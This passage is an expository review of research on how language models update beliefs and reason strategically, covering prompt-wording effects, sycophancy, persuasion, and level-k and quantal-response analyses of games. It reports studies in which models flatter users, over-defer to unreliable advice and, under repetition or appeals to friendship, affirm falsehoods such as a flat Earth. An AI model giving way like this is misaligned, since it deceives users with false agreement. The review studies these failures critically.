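Changing one word in a question can greatly change the answers of even current models. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) had 106 models answer yes-or-no questions about 20 personal choices, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Models agreed with "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" 27 percentage points more often than with "Luna is the better choice, right?", and 103 of the 106 models agreed more often with the "maybe" wording. Part of the gap may come from meaning, since a model can agree without contradiction that Luna might be better and that Willow might be better. But the gap was still 21 points with "I should go with Luna,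 maybe?", a wording that this explanation fits less well.

Adding "right?" tends to make newer models agree less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (the shared name is a coincidence) agreed 28 points less often with this wording than when asked the neutral question "Is Luna the better choice?" But it agreed 48 points more often when the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Both wordings reveal that the user prefers Luna, so if that preference is evidence about the best name, they should shift the answer in the same direction. The newer models seem to react to a particular construction rather than discount the user's preference in general. However, these are matters of taste with one-word answers, so Parikh measured agreement, which may not reflect any belief.

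### Who made the choice

An older experiment suggests that headings like "You played", which Sobotka and colleagues used, can matter. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, make 96 visits to imaginary casinos. Each casino had two slot machines, which paid either $0.50 or nothing, and the prompt listed the results so far. The researchers then fitted a standard formula from the psychology of learning to the model's choices, with separate learning rates for good and bad surprises:

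new value = old value + α⁺ × (reward − old value), if the reward was above the old value

new value = old value + α⁻ × (reward − old value), if the reward was below it

The best fit had α⁺ = 0.87 and α⁻ = 0.10. Suppose the agent values a machine at $0.25 per play. A win raises the value to $0.47, and a loss on the next play lowers it only to $0.42. With both rates at 0.5, the same two plays would leave the value at $0.19. In the long run, an agent with the fitted rates values a machine that pays a quarter of the time at $0.37 on average, about three times its true value of $0.125. It values a machine that pays three quarters of the time at $0.48, when the true value is $0.375. The agent still ranks the two machines correctly, but the difference between their values shrinks from $0.25 to $0.11.

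When the prompt also reported what the unchosen machine would have paid, the pattern reversed for that machine, and the model learned more from bad results than from good ones. Both biases favour the choice already made. The asymmetry disappeared when someone else chose, although a win is equally informative about a machine whoever chose it.

Schubert and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry could still be rational, because networks they trained to maximise reward in such tasks developed the same three patterns. That would justify the asymmetry for choosing machines, but not for estimating what they pay. The values are also only implied beliefs. An agent that tended to repeat its last choice would produce a similar fit, since it too would seem to ignore losses.

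Later work does not support a general bias towards good news. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. Strongly worsening breathing measurements raised its estimate by 45 points on average, while matching improvements lowered it by 26. Low starting estimates have less room to fall, but some asymmetry remained after Zeng and Zhang corrected for this, except with the weakest evidence. The asymmetry isn't clearly an error, because a deterioration may be more informative than an improvement of the same size.

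The model handled irrelevant additions well. Neutral information left its estimate unchanged, and repeated information moved it by less than one point on average.

Models also differ in how optimistic they are. In *OptimismBench* (2026), 14 of 16 models overestimated the likelihood of good outcomes relative to bad ones, while Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models tended to underestimate it.

### Assigned roles

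A persona is a character that the prompt assigns to the model. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) gave GPT-4.1 a slot machine with undisclosed odds and one of three personas: Rich ($10,000), Middle ($500) or Poor ($50). In each of up to 50 rounds, the model could bet or stop. It lasted 37.4 rounds on average as Poor, 7.8 as Middle and 1.1 as Rich. It also rated the risk out of 100 in each round, averaging 63 as Poor, 40 as Middle and 18 as Rich.

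The persona prompts changed the model's goal, so the number of rounds shows little about its beliefs. The prompt told Rich to "preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk" and Poor to "take calculated risks". One of the three machines was fair, so a bet on it had an expected gain of zero, and another lost money on average. A player with Rich's instructions should avoid both, and Rich placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions. These instructions are a simpler explanation of the results than prospect theory, which Dubedy connects them with. Prospect theory is Kahneman and Tversky's account of why people tend to avoid risk when they are ahead and seek it when they are behind.

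The Poor persona received much more feedback, but its risk ratings had almost no correlation with the round number (0.032). On a fair machine, a good forecaster's estimates shouldn't drift in a predictable direction (the martingale property), so the low correlation is weak evidence for the failure to update that Dubedy infers from it. The fairness ratings are better evidence of whether the model learned. Across all personas, it rated a machine that won half the time at 60 out of 100 and one that won 35% of the time at 54. The difference is small, but even 37 rounds on the worse machine would typically favour 35% over 50% by only about five to one. GPT-4.1 probably learned less than it could have, but the experiment can't show that its persona stopped it from learning.

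### A model's own earlier answers

An agent's prompt usually contains its own earlier output, which can act on it like evidence. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city and read its confidence from the network's output. A second prompt then let the model change its answer. This prompt either showed the first answer or replaced it with "xx". In most cases it also reported the answer of another language model and that model's accuracy. (The other model didn't exist.)

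Gemma changed its answer 13% of the time when its first answer was visible and 33% of the time when it was hidden. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 0.21, although the same network had produced it from the same question. Gemma wasn't simply copying, because when the researchers replaced its correct answer with a wrong one in an easy task about even numbers, it changed the wrong answer about 75% of the time.

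Criticism had the opposite effect. With two options, a Bayesian agent should switch when an adviser who disagrees is more accurate than the agent is confident. If its confidence is 0.8 and the adviser is right 70% of the time, its odds fall from 4 to 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7, and it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma gave way much too easily:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | A Bayesian agent switches below a confidence of | Gemma usually switched below a confidence of |
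|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The first row is the most surprising, since the prompt explained that 50% was random chance. Gemma's answers vary somewhat from run to run, but advice with 50% accuracy should not add to that variation. Overall, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule required, and supporting advice moved it only 1.1 times as far. GPT-4o also stuck to visible answers and overreacted to criticism. The early reasoning model o1-preview stuck to visible answers too, but the researchers couldn't read its confidence to test for overreaction.

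Challenges that contain no information can lower accuracy. *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a 2025 evaluation, used 237 questions from the Chinese nursing licence exam. Over three rounds of challenges, GPT-4o changed 41 right answers to wrong ones and 18 wrong answers to right ones. Calculated from its final score, these changes affected about a quarter of its right answers and about a quarter of its wrong ones, so it was about as likely to abandon a right answer as to correct a wrong one.

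Keeping a written record of beliefs, as Filbry and colleagues recommended, can make a model's later estimates less accurate. Zeng and Zhang kept a patient's current data fixed and changed only the earlier risk estimate in the prompt. Raising that estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 points. An earlier estimate can legitimately stand in for older data, but seeing their real previous estimates made all eight open models in the study less accurate on average. Qwen3-8B's error, for example, grew in 46% of cases and shrank in 30%.

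### Long conversations and long reading

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers before and after a long task. In one task, two models debated opposite sides of a moral dilemma, or of whether to help with a risky request, for ten rounds. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures before answering 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control. The researchers also gave the models practical tasks in which each available action implied a position. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the position changed.

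| Model | Debate: stated belief | Debate: behaviour | Reading: stated belief | Reading: behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |

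These figures include any answers that would have changed anyway. For GPT-5's stated political beliefs, the number of such answers must be small, because only 1.7% changed after it had done its own web research. The debate figures are harder to interpret because the researchers chose risky requests on which models already disagreed, and these are presumably the easiest positions to shift.

An argument can give a model good reason to change its mind, and a book can contain facts it lacks, but the content of the arguments seems to explain only part of the change in beliefs. When another model tried to persuade GPT-5 with information, GPT-5's stated belief changed in 73% of cases. Appeals to empathy changed it in 66%, though they should provide much less evidence about whether a request is safe.

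In tests of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the models' stated beliefs shifted in the first few rounds, while their behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. An operator who checks only what an agent says early in a session could miss a later change in what it does.

### Repetition and pressure

Repetition alone has a fairly weak influence on all but the oldest models. Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona repeated each of 100 false statements, such as "All fungi are plants", 50 times in a single conversation. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports the results for seven models. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth, and sometimes alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement. It affirmed falsehoods in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies, compared with 3.1%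 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and less than 1.5% for each of the other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 0.08%, or four replies. The rates may be slightly too high, because the researchers also counted replies that rejected the statement but introduced another serious error.

The effect mostly disappeared outside the original conversation. When the researchers showed the same models the mistaken replies in new chats, most models corrected most of them.

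Rodriguez and colleagues also tried 33 increasingly hostile prompts, ending in insults. DeepSeek-R1 appeared to be the easiest to persuade, but according to the university's own account (Kelley, *Study*), this was mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. None of the seven models is recent, so these rates are weak evidence about models released in 2026.

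Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, used more elaborate pressure on newer models. In their account, a core belief is one on which many others depend, so people tend to keep it even when they can't answer an argument against it. They tested five candidates: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. They appealed to friendship, questioned whether a model trained on text can know anything, accused the model of evasive rhetoric and used its earlier concessions against it, but gave no evidence against any of the five beliefs.

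All eight models from October 2025 abandoned facts in response to appeals to trust and partnership. In one conversation, DeepSeek's reasoning model said that it was setting aside its training data and that the Earth was flat. Some of the eight models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals but eventually yielded to philosophical scepticism. They first conceded that they couldn't verify their own reasoning, and then concluded that they couldn't vouch for the particular fact.

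This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Sokol and colleagues counted a model as having given way if it did so in one of five runs, and they counted suspending judgement the same as endorsing the falsehood. They don't report how often either happened. They also didn't try the same script on people, some of whom might also give in just to end the conversation. The results do show that no tested model kept to these facts under every kind of pressure. They don't show whether a model that wrote "the Earth is flat" would then plan a flight path accordingly or was only going along with the user.

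### When deference is rational

Users often know things that a model doesn't, so some deference to them is reasonable. Sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, might then be ordinary updating with too much weight on one source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this idea on two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added the same claim supporting a wrong option, attributing it to the user, an acquaintance, an expert, a reference work or a lookup tool.

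The models followed credible sources much more often than they followed users. They also followed a source more often when the prompt stated a higher accuracy for it (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and an expert backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the expert more often than with the user. A desire to please doesn't seem to explain the deference to users, because the models deferred about as much when the prompt said that only a private grader would see the answer.

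Even a confident model can be right to follow a reliable source. Suppose a question has ten options, and the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and option X 0.05. The user then picks X, and the user's errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. If the user is right 90% of the time, the probability of X should rise to 0.81. If the user is right only 20% of the time, it should rise to 0.11. Switching to X makes sense here only if the user is right more than two thirds of the time. Few users would meet that standard on difficult exam questions, but many would on questions about their own work or health.

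Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from an acquaintance. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) measured this difference on uncertain questions, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. A third party's opinion moved GPT-4o-mini's log odds by 0.32, and attributing the same opinion to the user added only 0.08. For the small Llama 3.2 3B, a third party's opinion had almost no effect, but attributing it to the user added 0.62, which nearly doubles the odds.

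Atwell and colleagues also report that deferring to the user increased a model's error when it had already updated too far, and usually reduced the error when it had updated too little. This follows almost automatically from their method, which calculates the correct answer without the user's opinion. Any push towards the user's view therefore makes an overestimate worse and an underestimate better, unless it overshoots.

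The defence therefore justifies models' greater trust in sources with better records, and probably some of the changes in their beliefs after debates and reading. It can also justify giving some weight to a user's first assertion, or to a challenge from someone who objects mainly when the model is wrong. It doesn't justify Gemma's response to a coin-flipping adviser, the confidence Gemma gained from seeing its own answer, GPT-3.5's drift over 50 repetitions or the effect of appeals to friendship. It also can't explain why "maybe?" persuades models better than "right?", since a user who sounds less sure provides weaker evidence.

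Models that defer less to users can also reject good corrections. In a comparison by Shapira and colleagues, Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, so Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic. But when the same suggestion came from a credible source, Opus 5 adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Prompts that warned models against deferring to users also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

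## Depth of reasoning and noisy choice in games

In a game, an opponent's move can depend on what the opponent expects the agent to do, so the agent needs a belief about the opponent's beliefs, including those about the agent itself. Economists have several models of players who reason imperfectly about such nested beliefs, and researchers now fit these models to the choices of language models. They infer the beliefs implied by a player's actions and estimate how consistently the player acts on them.

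### The beauty contest and level-k reasoning

In the beauty contest, every player picks a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. The level-k model starts from a level-0 player, who doesn't think about the others at all. Random picks average 50, so the level-0 guess is 50. A level-1 player expects everyone else to be at level 0 and guesses 2/3 × 50 = 33.3. A level-2 player expects the others to guess 33.3 and guesses 22.2, and a level-3 player guesses 14.8. In general,

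guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

(This ignores the small effect of a player's own guess on the average.) The guesses approach 0. The game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', is for every player to guess 0.

A deeper guess can lose. Suppose an agent faces ten others, five who guess 50 and five who guess 33.3. If the agent guesses 22.2, the target is 26.6 and the agent wins. If it guesses 14.8, the target is 26.2, and the players who guessed 33.3 are closer. A guess of 0, the equilibrium, also loses. The equilibrium is a good choice only for a player who expects the others to guess near it.

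The cognitive hierarchy model drops the assumption that everyone else is exactly one level lower. A step-k player expects a mixture of all the lower steps, in proportions taken from a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

expected share at step j = (τ^j ÷ j!) ÷ (sum of τ^m ÷ m! for m from 0 to k − 1)

In an example with τ = 1.5 from Kader and Lee (2025), *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, a step-2 player expects 40% of the others to be at step 0 and 60% at step 1. Their average guess is 40, so the step-2 player guesses 26.7, compared with 22.2 for a level-2 player. A step-3 player guesses 23.9, so a guess of 24 could come from a step-3 player or from a level-2 player who is slightly off. A reported depth therefore means little unless the researcher names the behavioral model used to estimate it.

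### Quantal response

Level-k players never slip, but the quantal response model allows for mistakes:

P(a) = exp(λ × u(a)) ÷ (sum of exp(λ × u(a′)) over all actions a′)

Here u(a) is the expected payoff of action a, and λ measures how strongly payoffs affect the choice. With two actions whose payoffs differ by 1, a player picks the better one with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−λ)), which is 50% for λ = 0, 73% for λ = 1 and 95% for λ = 3. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player responds in this noisy way to the noisy choices of the others.

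The model predicts that mistakes are common when they lose few points. In the two-type game, after the opponent plays A, A, B, action A is worth 0.63 points and B 0.37. An agent with λ = 3 plays A only 68% of the time, even if its beliefs are perfect.

The value of λ also depends on the units of the payoffs. If the same game paid 100 points for a match instead of one, an agent that behaved the same way would have a λ of 0.03.

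### Model guesses compared with human guesses

In *Strategizing with AI* (*Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, 2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues had five models play 16 versions of the beauty contest from earlier experiments with people, collecting 50 answers per model for each version. In the version with 18 players and a target of two thirds of the average, students had averaged 36.73, while the models' averages ranged from 2.80 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.24 for GPT-4o mini. With a target of half the average, students had averaged 27.05, and the models' averages ranged from 2.00 to 20.42.

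HSE University's news item about the study, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, describes the models as playing "too smart" and often losing because they expect too much logic from people. The averages only partly support this. Against 17 typical students, the winning number in the two-thirds game would be about 24, so GPT-4o mini was close and Llama was far too low. In the other game, where the winning number would be about 13, Claude Sonnet 4's average of 12.72 was almost exactly right. GPT-4o's 20.42 was too high, which implies that it expected too little logic from the students, if anything.

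The ambiguity comes partly from the prompt, which described each model as having the same skills, knowledge and intelligence as its opponents. A model facing students might therefore try to win or to play like a student. The prompt also didn't mention a prize.

Rewording the rules could change a model's apparent depth of reasoning. When Alekseenko and colleagues replaced words in the prompt with synonyms, GPT-4o mini's average guess in the two-thirds game rose from 22.24 to 33.52, which corresponds to a drop from level 2 to level 1 reasoning. When they described the game as a television contest with stones, Llama's average guess fell to zero in 10 of the 16 versions. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same.

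### The dominant strategy in the two-player game

In the two-player beauty contest, a player can choose optimally without predicting the opponent's guess. The target is a third of the sum of the two guesses, which is below their midpoint, so the lower guess always wins. A guess of 0 can at worst tie. It is therefore weakly dominant, meaning that it is never worse than any alternative and sometimes better.

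Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' 500 explanations for the two-player versions, and it found none that identified this. GPT-4o mini, for example, started from a guess of 50, worked down to 33 and settled on 22.

Alekseenko and colleagues also write that the models failed to play the dominant strategy, but this claim is too strong. Against an audience at an academic conference on decision-making, Llama averaged 0.88 with a standard deviation of 4.35. Forty-eight guesses of 0 and two of 22 would give exactly these figures, so Llama may have played the dominant strategy almost every time. But against first-year students Llama averaged 18.66, and the other four models also guessed higher against students. These differences are better evidence than the explanations are that the models didn't see that 0 can't lose, because a player who sees this has no reason to care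 who the opponent is.

People miss it too. The students in the original experiment averaged 35.57, and the conference audience, who should have known better, averaged 21.73.

### Reasoning models and standard models

Kader and Lee compared three standard models with three reasoning models in the beauty contest and two other games, collecting 100 answers from each model in each version. The table gives their estimates of τ. In the guessing game, two players each have their own range of allowed numbers, and each tries to match a multiple of the other's guess. For example, one player might aim for half of the other's number, while the other aims for 1.5 times the first player's.

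| Player | Beauty contest, 2/3 | Beauty contest, 4/3 | Beauty contest, two players | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 4.42 | 0.95 | 7.09 | 2.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 2.33 | 1.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (reasoning) | 2.46 | 0.00 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 0.00 | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.87 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | not tested |
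| People in earlier studies | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 1.78 |

The reasoning models generally did better. In the two-player beauty contest, o1-preview played almost exactly as a fully rational player would, so not every model from 2024 missed the dominant strategy. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got nearly every practice question about best responses in the guessing game wrong, and Kader and Lee excluded both models from that game.

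The models' estimated levels of reasoning drop sharply when the target is 4/3 of the average, even though the arithmetic is no harder. The level-k guesses then rise from 50 to 66.7, 88.9 and 100, so a player needs fewer steps to reach the equilibrium. Kader and Lee suspect that the models' training data mostly described versions in which the guesses fall. If so, the models may be recalling their level instead of calculating it.

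Some of the estimates are also much less certain than they look. The 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 4's estimate of 4.00 runs from 0.00 to 4.23. The human estimate of 0.00 in the standard game would mean that nobody thought about the other players, although people in such experiments typically look like a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2. Also, τ summarises differences between people in a human experiment, but for a language model it summarises differences between repeated answers from one network.

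Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, tested 22 models on 13 games and estimated depth and noise together. Their paper, from the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, assumes a population with Poisson-distributed levels, in which

λ at level k = γ × k

The parameter γ allows for differences between games. With γ = 1, for example, a level-3 player has λ = 3.

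The reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, led in most of the games, though some smaller models matched or beat them in particular ones. Prompting for step-by-step thinking helped some of the weaker models but could distract stronger ones. GPT-4o appeared to reason more deeply when the prompt assigned it female traits rather than male ones. Its weights were the same in both cases, so a fixed limit on its ability can't explain the difference.

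When depth is linked to precision, level-0 players have λ = 0 and choose at random. They make up a share exp(−τ) of the population, which is below 5% only if τ is at least 3. A language model that always gives the best reply to a naive opponent, and reasons no further, is shallow but never chooses at random, so this method must either overstate its depth or fit its choices badly.

### Depth as a guess about the opponent

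A player might guess 22.2 because it can't reason any further or because it thinks its opponents won't. To distinguish these explanations, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (*LLMs as Strategic Agents*, 2025) first told eight models their opponents' level of reasoning, so the models only had to find the best response. They then let the models choose how many levels to reason.

They used three games. One was a beauty contest with unusual numbers, in which eleven players choose between 1,250 and 8,761 and aim for 90% of the average. Another was the 11–20 money request game, in which asking for slightly less than the opponent earns a bonus. The third was a payoff table with no story attached, which they invented so that it couldn't have appeared in the models' training data. If level-0 players choose at random, players at levels 1 to 6 should choose C, B, D, E, F and A respectively. Each level therefore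 has a different answer, and a model can't find the right letter by extending an obvious pattern.

Most of the models could respond correctly to opponents that reasoned fairly deeply, and the reasoning models did clearly better. In the beauty contest, many of the errors were arithmetic. Widening the margin for a correct answer from 5% to 10% often improved the scores considerably.

When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli told the models only that their opponents were human, most models stopped much earlier. OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking most often stopped at level 3. In 37% of its runs, Claude reached its final number, calculated further, and then returned to that number. In one trace it calculated the next level, 3,285, but returned to 3,650 on the grounds that most people would use only a few steps.

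In a separate experiment with the ordinary two-thirds game, they varied the description of the opponents. The table gives each model's most common level of reasoning, where ∞ means the model went directly to the equilibrium.

| Model | Humans | Language models | Experts | Copies of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| o3-mini | 2 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 2 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ |
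| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 4 | 4 | ∞ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 3 | ∞ | ∞ |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2 | ∞ | 5 | ∞ |

One word in the prompt moved o3 from level 2 to the equilibrium, so level 2 was not the limit of its reasoning. Its level-2 guess of 22.2 was also a good choice against people, since it is close to the number that would have beaten the students in the earlier experiment. A level-k model fitted only to o3's level-2 guesses would make it look more limited than it is.

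These prompts explained what level-0 and level-1 players do and told the models to use that chain of reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence that models can apply level-k reasoning and adjust it to the opponent, but weaker evidence that they would reason this way in a negotiation not described in these terms.

A player doesn't have to work through many steps to reach a high level either. With human opponents in the 90% game, o3-mini's most common level was 9, although it wrote down only about three steps on average. A player can skip most of the chain of reasoning if it knows where the chain ends. The level assigned to a guess also depends on what level-0 players are assumed to pick. Claude described 3,650 as level-3 thinking in one trace and as level 2 in another. It is level 3 if level-0 players pick the midpoint of the range.

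### Heuristics when the chain has no end

In the money request game, each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other receives an extra 20. The natural level-0 request is 20, so a level-1 player asks for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on down to 11. Nobody can ask for 10, so the best reply to 11 is 20, and the sequence repeats.

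In the only equilibrium, both players randomize. The opponent must request 20 with probability 1/20 for a request of 19 to earn the same average as the safe 20. The same calculation gives probabilities of 2/20 for 19, 3/20 for 18, 4/20 for 17 and 5/20 for 16, which leaves 5/20 for 15. Against such an opponent, every request from 15 to 20 earns 20 shekels on average.

People mostly behave like level-2 and level-3 players in this game. Of the six models that Kader and Lee tested, only Gemini 2.0 Flash with reasoning did as well as people. The others showed little sign of thinking beyond level 1, including o1-preview, which had ranked first in the other two games. A model's depth of reasoning in one game is therefore a poor predictor of its depth in another.

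The models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested often stopped tracing best responses in this game. Some named the equilibrium and chose a number from its range, especially against experts, but they settled on one number or a few instead of randomising in the right proportions. Raising the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference. In one trace, o3-mini worked out that every request from 15 to 20 would earn the same, then chose 15 because it was the lowest. Other models went straight to the highest or lowest number allowed.

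Choosing 15 loses nothing in a single round against an opponent who plays the equilibrium. In a repeated game, an opponent who noticed the habit could ask for 14 and receive 34 shekels each time, while the model received 15. This is plausibly bounded rationality in Simon's sense, because the shortcut saves effort but leads to a predictable mistake.

### Empty answers and framing

Some apparent limits on models' rationality are artifacts of the experiment. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) checked their earlier quantal-response study, which covered 1,855 games between seven models, against the original transcripts and withdrew many of its findings.

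In its main game, each player draws a private number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. Each player also sets a threshold for challenging the other's claim. A challenger who catches a bluff takes 4 points from the bluffer, but one who challenges a true claim gives the other player 2 points.

Pechon-Elkins and Chun limited each answer to 1,024 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used up this allowance and returned nothing in 1,274 of its 1,280 moves. Their program recorded each empty answer as a claim of 1 with a challenge threshold of 5. The same thing happened to 1,101 of GPT-5-mini's moves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 78% of Kimi's moves were empty answers that the program recorded as defections. In the first version of their paper, Pechon-Elkins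 and Chun interpreted these defections as strategic timing and reported a λ of 1.10 for Kimi.

The substitutions could also make a model look more rational than it was. In an auction, the program replaced unusable answers with a bid of half the item's value to the player, which is the equilibrium bid. Kimi gave no usable answer in 89% of its auction moves, so it looked almost perfectly rational.

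The first version also wrongly reported that the models' bluffing settled close to the equilibrium rate of 0.34. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had calculated that equilibrium from payoffs that the game didn't use. In the real game, a player who draws a 1, 2 or 3 should bluff two thirds of the time. The measured bluffing rate was also too low, because recorded claims of 1 had pulled the average down. Among genuine answers, the rate varied between 0.48 and 0.64 over the course of a game and didn't settle.

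The program made the recorded moves, so they contain no information about how the model would choose under a token limit. Running out of tokens is still a real limit on computation, and it is a problem for an agent that can't answer in time.

Framing mattered as well. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the game in three ways and had GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each play ten games against themselves under each description. These are the rates of bluffing on a 1, 2 or 3:

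| Model | Original story | Formal description | Payoffs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Under the original description, GPT-4o-mini seems far too timid for a rational player. Under the other two, its rate is almost exactly the equilibrium's. The incentives were the same throughout. Only the original version used the word "bluff", and the other two showed the range of allowed claims more prominently, so it isn't clear which change mattered. (The first version of the paper had reported no bluffing at all under the new descriptions, because the analysis treated missing data as zeros.)

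The fitted values of λ are hard to interpret as measures of rationality. In the bluffing game, GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ, at 1.11, although it bluffed on only 11% of its low numbers in the main experiment. The fits still used the payoff formula from the first version, which had incorrect payoffs. A fixed bluffing rate for each model, which ignores payoffs, predicted choices outside the fitted data at least as well as quantal response did.

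In the prisoner's dilemma, the estimated λ was zero for all six models with usable data. About 90% of the genuine choices were to cooperate, whereas a λ of zero implies random choice, with cooperation half the time. This is probably because the payoff formula favoured defection. The fitting procedure didn't allow a negative λ, so zero was the closest fit to a player who consistently chose the action with the lower payoff under the formula. A low λ may therefore mean that a player is noisy, or that the researcher has misunderstood the player's objective.

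A language model chooses each token with a probability proportional to exp(score ÷ sampling temperature), which has the same form as quantal response. Halving the temperature sharpens those choices as doubling λ would, without changing the model's understanding of the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun ran every model at a temperature of 1 and couldn't separate the effects of temperature and λ.

### What a fitted level can identify

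A level-k fit can show what a player expected only if different levels lead to different moves. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) show that many games do not meet this condition. Suppose two players divide a pile of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. A level-0 player claims some of the items, and a level-1 player claims the rest. A level-2 player then claims what the level-0 player did, so no amount of data on these claims can distinguish level 0 from level 2.

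Zhang and Sarkar built four games in which nine or ten levels of reasoning have distinct moves, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. When the prompt described the opponent's level, DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen chose the exact move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Sonnet did so in 41% to 54%, but it was within one level in at least 91% of trials in every game.

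Sonnet's individual best responses were almost all correct, but it took one step too few against deeper opponents. The errors began at about the point where the prompts switched from describing opponents in words to giving their level as a number. Sonnet may therefore have miscounted the levels, which would be a much less serious fault than being unable to think another step ahead.

The models did much worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. Zhang and Sarkar generated these moves with quantal response at λ = 10, after rescaling the payoffs to the range 0 to 1. Accuracy was 81% to 91% in a version of the money request game but below 3% in a bargaining game. In the bargaining game, each player demands up to 20 points and receives that amount if the two demands total at most 20. Otherwise, the player with the lower demand receives 80% of it and the other player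 receives nothing.

The bargaining score probably understates the models' ability, because it ignores the noise in the opponent's moves. A level-1 opponent's best demand is 19, so 18 is scored as the correct answer. But at this λ the opponent demands 19 only 41% of the time and often asks for less. Against this mix of demands, 18 earns 5.9 points on average and 15 earns 10.5. A model that accounted for the noise and demanded 15 would therefore be assigned the wrong level, despite earning nearly twice the points.

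## Whether errors come from limited computation, retrieval or role-play

Suppose a model cooperates in the last round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Defecting would earn more, since the opponent can't retaliate afterwards. The model may not have been able to work this out with the computation available to it. It may have recognised a repeated prisoner's dilemma and returned the usual advice, which is to cooperate. Or it may have been playing the role of a friendly assistant, which wouldn't betray someone at the last moment. The move is the same in each case, so to find the cause, a researcher has to change the conditions and see whether the error changes too.

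### Limited computation

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) gives the formula for how good a thinking strategy is in a particular environment:

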